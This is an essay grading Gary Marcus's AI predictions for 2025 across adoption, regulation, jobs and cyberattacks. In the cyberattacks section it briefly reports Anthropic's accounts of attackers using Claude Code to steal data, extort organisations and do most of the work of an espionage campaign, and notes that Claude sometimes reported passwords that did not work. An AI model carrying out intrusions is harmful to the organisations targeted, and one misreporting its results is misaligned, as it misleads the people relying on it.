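Item 20 depends on the difference between experimenting with AI and using it in production. A company that gives its staff a chatbot, or lets one team test an AI tool for three months, is experimenting. If the tool makes things up, an employee notices and the mistake does little harm. In production, the tool handles the company's real work every day and at full volume, such as answering customers or processing their claims, and somebody is responsible for its mistakes. Production use requires a much lower error rate, and the company also has to do the tedious work of connecting the model to old databases and rewriting procedures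 around it.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey published in November, 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to scale it across the whole enterprise. 39% were experimenting with AI agents, and 23% were scaling one somewhere in the business. The US Census Bureau asked a stricter question of a much broader sample, including very small firms, and found in mid-2025 that between 9% and 10% used AI to produce goods or services. Both results are consistent with "tentative" adoption.

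Sceptics preferred a more dramatic number from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI and that only 5% had put a custom-built tool into production. The study drew on 52 interviews and a survey of 153 managers. Its test was a measurable effect on profit within months, which is hard for any new technology to achieve. McKinsey's survey is better evidence for Marcus, though it too relies on what managers say about their own companies.

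Programming was again the exception. Anthropic reported that by August 2025 Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year with the company had grown almost sevenfold. Spending on that scale suggests that these customers had moved beyond experiments. Most businesses had not. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that in early 2026 OpenAI was still recruiting four big consulting firms to help its clients get past pilot projects.

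Item 19, on o3, is harder to grade because OpenAI never published how many people or companies used it. The best clue comes from Altman, who wrote in August that before GPT-5, only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and less than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. o3 was one of several such models, so its share must have been smaller. Marcus was probably right that few consumers would adopt it.

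The reason he gave, o3's price relative to its robustness, is less well supported. On 10 June OpenAI cut the price for developers by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input. Subscribers paid nothing extra for o3, yet most still didn't use it. Many probably never opened the menu where they could choose it, since use of reasoning models among subscribers more than tripled within days when GPT-5 began choosing for them. GPT-5 also replaced o3 as OpenAI's main reasoning model after less than four months, which left companies little time to adopt o3 widely.

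### Regulation in the United States and Europe

The first claim in item 4, that US consumers would still have very little protection from the risks of generative AI, was true. On his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests. Congress passed one relevant law, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

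The states were more active. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop them from regulating AI for ten years, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted during the year, most of them narrow. The most important for AI developers was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. But it deals mainly with catastrophic risks and much less with everyday harm to consumers, and it did not take effect until 1 January 2026, the day after Marcus's deadline. A second Californian law, on companion chatbots, took effect the same day.

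His second claim was that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance. Some evidence supports this. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and South Korea and Vietnam passed laws that, like the EU's, impose stricter duties on riskier uses. But Japan's law, passed in May, promotes AI and contains no penalties, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation as excessive at a summit in Paris in February.

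In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay was meant to reduce the burden on companies and give them time to prepare. A government could still use the Act as a model, but "increasingly" is hard to justify in a year when the Commission was trying to postpone some of the Act's central parts, so the second half of item 4 is closer to false than true.

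The AI Safety Institutes in item 5 began 2025 with little legal power and gained none during the year. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a brief to help industry and guard against foreign threats. Both tested models before release by agreement with the developers, but neither could stop a release. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the international network of such institutes, comes closest to being an exception. It can in principle restrict a dangerous model, but its enforcement powers were not due to start until August 2026.

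### Previews, lawsuits, power and jobs

OpenAI's July announcement of its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a clear example of an early preview (item 11), because the company said then that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, by contrast, was available to the public on the day of its launch.

Radiologists were in greater demand than ever (item 12). American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress, even though hospitals could choose from hundreds of approved AI tools for reading scans.

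Copyright lawsuits went on all year (item 14). Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the New York Times was still suing OpenAI in December.

Power became a bottleneck (item 15). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that his company risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in. In August, Google said that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. Google disclosed more than most of its competitors, but it gave no total for all requests or for training.

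AI replaced far less than 10% of the workforce (item 16). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced US job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 cuts in 2025. Ten per cent of American workers would be more than 16 million people. Challenger's count misses vacancies that companies left unfilled and includes cuts for which AI was only an excuse, but no plausible correction would bring it near Marcus's threshold.

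### Cyberattacks

Two reports by Anthropic are relevant to item 24. In August the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets, and Claude sometimes slowed them down by reporting passwords that didn't work.

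Generative AI clearly played "an important causal role" in that campaign, but it is less clear whether the attack was "large-scale". Anthropic used that phrase, and 30 organisations is a lot for one small team to attack at once. But the attack was minor compared with earlier disasters such as the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. Outside security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account. A lenient grader could mark item 24 true based on Anthropic's description, while someone who expected damage on the scale of WannaCry would mark it false.

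## Marcus's score of 16 out of 17 and the objections to it

Marcus graded his 2025 list in a single paragraph at the start of his predictions for 2026. "By my count", he wrote, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions had proved correct. He made this count before the year ended. *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025), on a litigation technology blog, had picked up his post by 22 December.

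Marcus gave no marks for individual items and did not say which one he had got wrong. In the rest of the paragraph he summarized the year, mentioning six of the 17 items: AGI, the Marcus-Brundage tasks, profits, reliability, hallucinations and agents. He also mentioned moats and neurosymbolic AI, from the medium-confidence group, and called GPT-5 underwhelming. Some of his other remarks, such as his claim that OpenAI had lost much of its lead, match nothing on the list. He did not score the eight medium- and low-confidence items.

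The one miss is presumably among the 11 high-confidence items that Marcus left out of the paragraph, and he does not appear to have named it since. It is most likely item 4, because its claim about Europe's growing influence is the clearest failure in that group. His total is still about right, since someone who graded the 17 items one by one could reach 16 without being especially generous.

Leaving out the other eight predictions made his record look better than it was. Three of them held (items 19, 20 and 22), the forecast of falling valuations failed, and whether the remaining four held depends on how one reads their wording. But a full tally would also have helped him by showing that his sorting by confidence was informative, since he was wrong more often about the predictions he was less sure of, as a forecaster should be.

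Marcus had been more forthcoming in his review of 2024. He gave himself only partial credit for predicting a year of AI disillusionment, and conceded that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

### The dispute over the 2024 list

The argument about how Marcus grades himself began with that earlier review, in which he claimed seven out of seven for his main 2024 predictions. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, for a critique. Habryka posted one between April and August 2025, judging by the discussion, in which people could already use o3 but were still waiting for GPT-5. The exchange concerns only the 2024 list, because nobody could grade the 2025 predictions yet.

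Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened. He then gave each prediction a mark between 0 and 1.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten GPT-4 level models | 0.35 | He counted more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
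| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, though the leading companies had stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made enormous profits |
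| Total | 3.25 out of 7 | |

Habryka allowed that four out of seven would also be a reasonable result, and thought that five would be a stretch.

Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and "redolent of motivated reasoning". He was most annoyed that Habryka gave him zero for the second prediction. He said he had taken a risk by predicting that GPT-5 was not imminent when practically everybody thought it was. He also accused Habryka of inventing his own definition of profits, and argued that a company can try out AI without adopting it.

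He was right about what people had expected. Another participant found that prediction markets in January 2024 had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving within the year at 76%. But Marcus had predicted "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5", which is much safer than predicting no GPT-5. He had also put it in brackets after "No massive advance", and o1 and o3 were a massive advance by most measures, whatever OpenAI called them. As one commenter pointed out, if only the name mattered, OpenAI could have made the prediction false by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

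Marcus had a better case on profits and adoption, and several commenters took his side. One agreed with him on almost all seven predictions and had grown steadily more doubtful about LLMs during 2024. Another thought Marcus clearly never meant to include the profits of companies that supply AI developers. A third said that trying to adopt AI was very different from succeeding. Habryka's marks for these two predictions look too low, and raising each to a half would bring the total to just over four.

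A grader who inverts a prediction has to say what would have made it false, which is useful with a word like "modest" but doesn't remove the vagueness. Habryka took the opposite of modest adoption to be adoption either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. Much lies between those extremes, and he and Marcus disagreed about where 2024 fell.

The test also doesn't account for how hard a prediction was to make. Item 14 on the 2025 list, about copyright lawsuits, would earn full marks even though hardly anyone doubted it. One commenter did raise difficulty. The prediction of seven to ten GPT-4 level models might have seemed bold to the people Marcus talked to, but it was low to Habryka's acquaintances, who had followed Nvidia's production plans and expected dozens.

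### Other graders

Nobody appears to have published a detailed rival scoring of the 2025 list. Many commenters on Marcus's December review were more interested in why chatbots contradict themselves, or whether AGI is worth having, than in his count. Other forecasters have received closer scrutiny. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked how that critic's forecasts turned out. In 2022, Luu reviewed the predictions of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, judging their reasoning as well as their results.

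The closest thing to an independent check of Marcus's list is Taylor's, which covers only item 2. She marked it correct, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but could not do any four of the ten tasks. Marcus's prediction allowed for four, so by her assessment it would have held even if AI had done somewhat better.

Her preference for specific predictions fits a common complaint about the rest of the list, that it lacks resolution criteria. One person guessed that people who expected AGI soon would either agree with most of the items or find them too loosely defined. Under the list, one of Marcus's readers asked whether 0% would satisfy item 16, on jobs, which it would. Another asked how anyone would know the true figure, and mentioned an article in which the staffing company Adecco wrote that 13% of workers in 2024 reported losing their jobs because of AI. Adecco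 gave no source for the number, and it is hard to believe. But a grader who accepted it would have to conclude that AI had passed Marcus's 10% limit before 2025 began.

Another objection is that Marcus graded his own predictions. The user who created *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* on Manifold, a play-money betting site, called his grading of the 2024 list "somewhat debatable" and disliked letting people score their own predictions, though this was a general objection rather than an accusation against Marcus. The alternatives also had problems, since traders who vote on an outcome may have bet on it, and the user hesitated to let an LLM decide bets on whether LLMs hallucinate.

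Dave Goldblatt did use LLMs as judges, on a much larger scale. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026) describes his dataset of 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims against the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and that his best claims were specific and technical. One reader noted on Hacker News that Marcus's predictions of a crash did badly, but others replied that it was too early to count those as wrong.

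No human verified the scores. Goldblatt said in the discussion that the main set rested on Claude's judgement, without a published table of evidence. ChatGPT was used for a more conservative cross-check, based on AI companies' documentation on 164 themes. Goldblatt accepted that using an LLM to score claims about LLMs was circular, and invited readers to report mistakes. One replied that he was asking other people to do the work he had skipped. The dataset is useful as an index of what Marcus has said, but the verdicts are weak evidence until somebody checks a good sample of them. The dataset also covers nearly four years of posts, so its overall result cannot confirm or refute the 16 out of 17.

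Goldblatt's method also counts each claim separately, which would be a limitation even if every verdict were correct. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains and giving less credit for a true claim that Marcus had used to support a false one. Another thought Marcus usually attaches an undeniable claim, such as that LLMs make mistakes, to a prediction of collapse with no date. For example, Marcus was right in his 2025 list that models would stay unreliable and profits would stay small, and both are reasons to expect valuations to fall. But valuations rose, and his forecast that they would fall was outside the group he chose to count.

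### Were the predictions too easy?

The main objection to the score is that most of the 17 items predicted the status quo, so they were easy to get right. Marcus replies that Musk and other prominent people were predicting the opposite. In December he recalled that "just a few months ago the world was rather different". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) likewise described talk of imminent AGI as "out of vogue".

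Taylor's collection of forecasts for 2025 includes others like Musk's. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous math problem with a million-dollar reward. An enthusiast on X thought the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor marked all three false.

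Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations and Altman's about agents bring the number of high-confidence items that somebody had publicly contradicted to at least four (1, 7, 9 and 16). Marcus deserves some credit for these, but how much depends on whether the people he disagreed with were typical. Taylor warns that they probably were not, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. The respondents to the AI Digest survey, a better sample of informed opinion, were far more cautious than Musk. It is also hard to find anyone who predicted that AI Safety Institutes would gain the power to stop dangerous models in 2025, or that OpenAI would give up early previews.

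A prediction that AI will keep failing at something can be risky, as Taylor's record shows. In 2023, LLMs could not solve her puzzle of writing 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She thought that by 2025 a model might solve it but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She marked this false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Marcus predicted in item 8 that "reasoning flubs" would continue. He was as sceptical as Taylor, but any reasoning mistake could count in his favour, while her forecast was tied to one kind of puzzle.

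The reader who rewrote the list in the voice of an AI enthusiast made a similar point. The rewrite covers 14 of the 25 items, with forecasts such as "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!" and the replacement of "up to 5%" of the workforce. An optimist and a pessimist could both have made these predictions, so their accuracy does little to show which of the two understands AI better. But the reader left out items 6 to 8, on unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors, which are harder to present as good news. They are also the predictions that follow most directly from Marcus's theory of how neural networks fail.

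Marcus seems to accept that a prediction is worth more when it surprises people. When he repeated his AGI prediction for 2026, he said that it "no longer will surprise many people".

### What a numerical score would show

If Marcus had given probabilities, a grader could have calculated his Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

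Marcus said only "high confidence", so his score depends on what he meant by it. With 16 correct predictions and one miss, the possibilities include these:

| If "high confidence" meant | Each correct prediction adds | The miss adds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.114 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.075 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.055 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.058 |

At 95% confidence, the 16 correct predictions add up to 0.04, and the miss brings the sum to 0.9425. Dividing by 17 gives 0.055. The score is slightly worse at 99% because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

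All of these are much better than 0.25, the score for guessing 50% on every item, but that is a silly standard for questions like whether copyright lawsuits would continue. Anyone who assumed that 2025 would resemble 2024 and put 95% on every item would have tied with Marcus at 0.055. To show skill, he would have to beat somebody else's probabilities for the same items. Suppose a rival agreed with him at 95% on everything except AGI, and gave Musk's AGI prediction a 50% chance. The rival would score 0.070, and Marcus's entire advantage would come from item 1, however many of the other 16 items came true.

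Marcus told his readers that Metaculus was setting up a page for his predictions, starting with the Brundage bet. Crowd forecasts made at the start of the year on all 17 items would provide the missing comparison.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 are a good example of the alternative. In December 2024 she answered a survey of the kind Marcus recommended to his readers, with five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about how much the public cared about AI. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after she answered.

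Her largest error was expecting the leading AI companies' annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12) to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low. A friend of hers estimated $6.4 billion, which would make her growth forecast less far off. Even precise questions can cause confusion. She at first thought she had got the number wrong by reading the question as one about revenue for the whole year.

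Cotra's misses are more informative than many of Marcus's correct predictions. They showed her how far she had been too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. If she had predicted only that both would rise, she would have been right but would not have learned this. For 2026, she named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and gave each a probability of about 80%, so she expected to be wrong about one of them.

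### The 2026 list

Marcus's "six or seven" predictions for 2026 included no AGI that year or the next, household robots that would be mostly demonstrations, and AI as an issue in the American midterm elections. In his last prediction, he said he expected to do less well than in 2025 because the field had become more realistic and more open to new ideas. As of December 2026, the AGI prediction is in dispute because OpenAI has adopted the label. The midterms prediction came true. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but said valuations might rise before they fell. They rose a long way in the first half of 2026, and Marcus (2026) did not announce that the bubble "may finally have popped" until 5 November.
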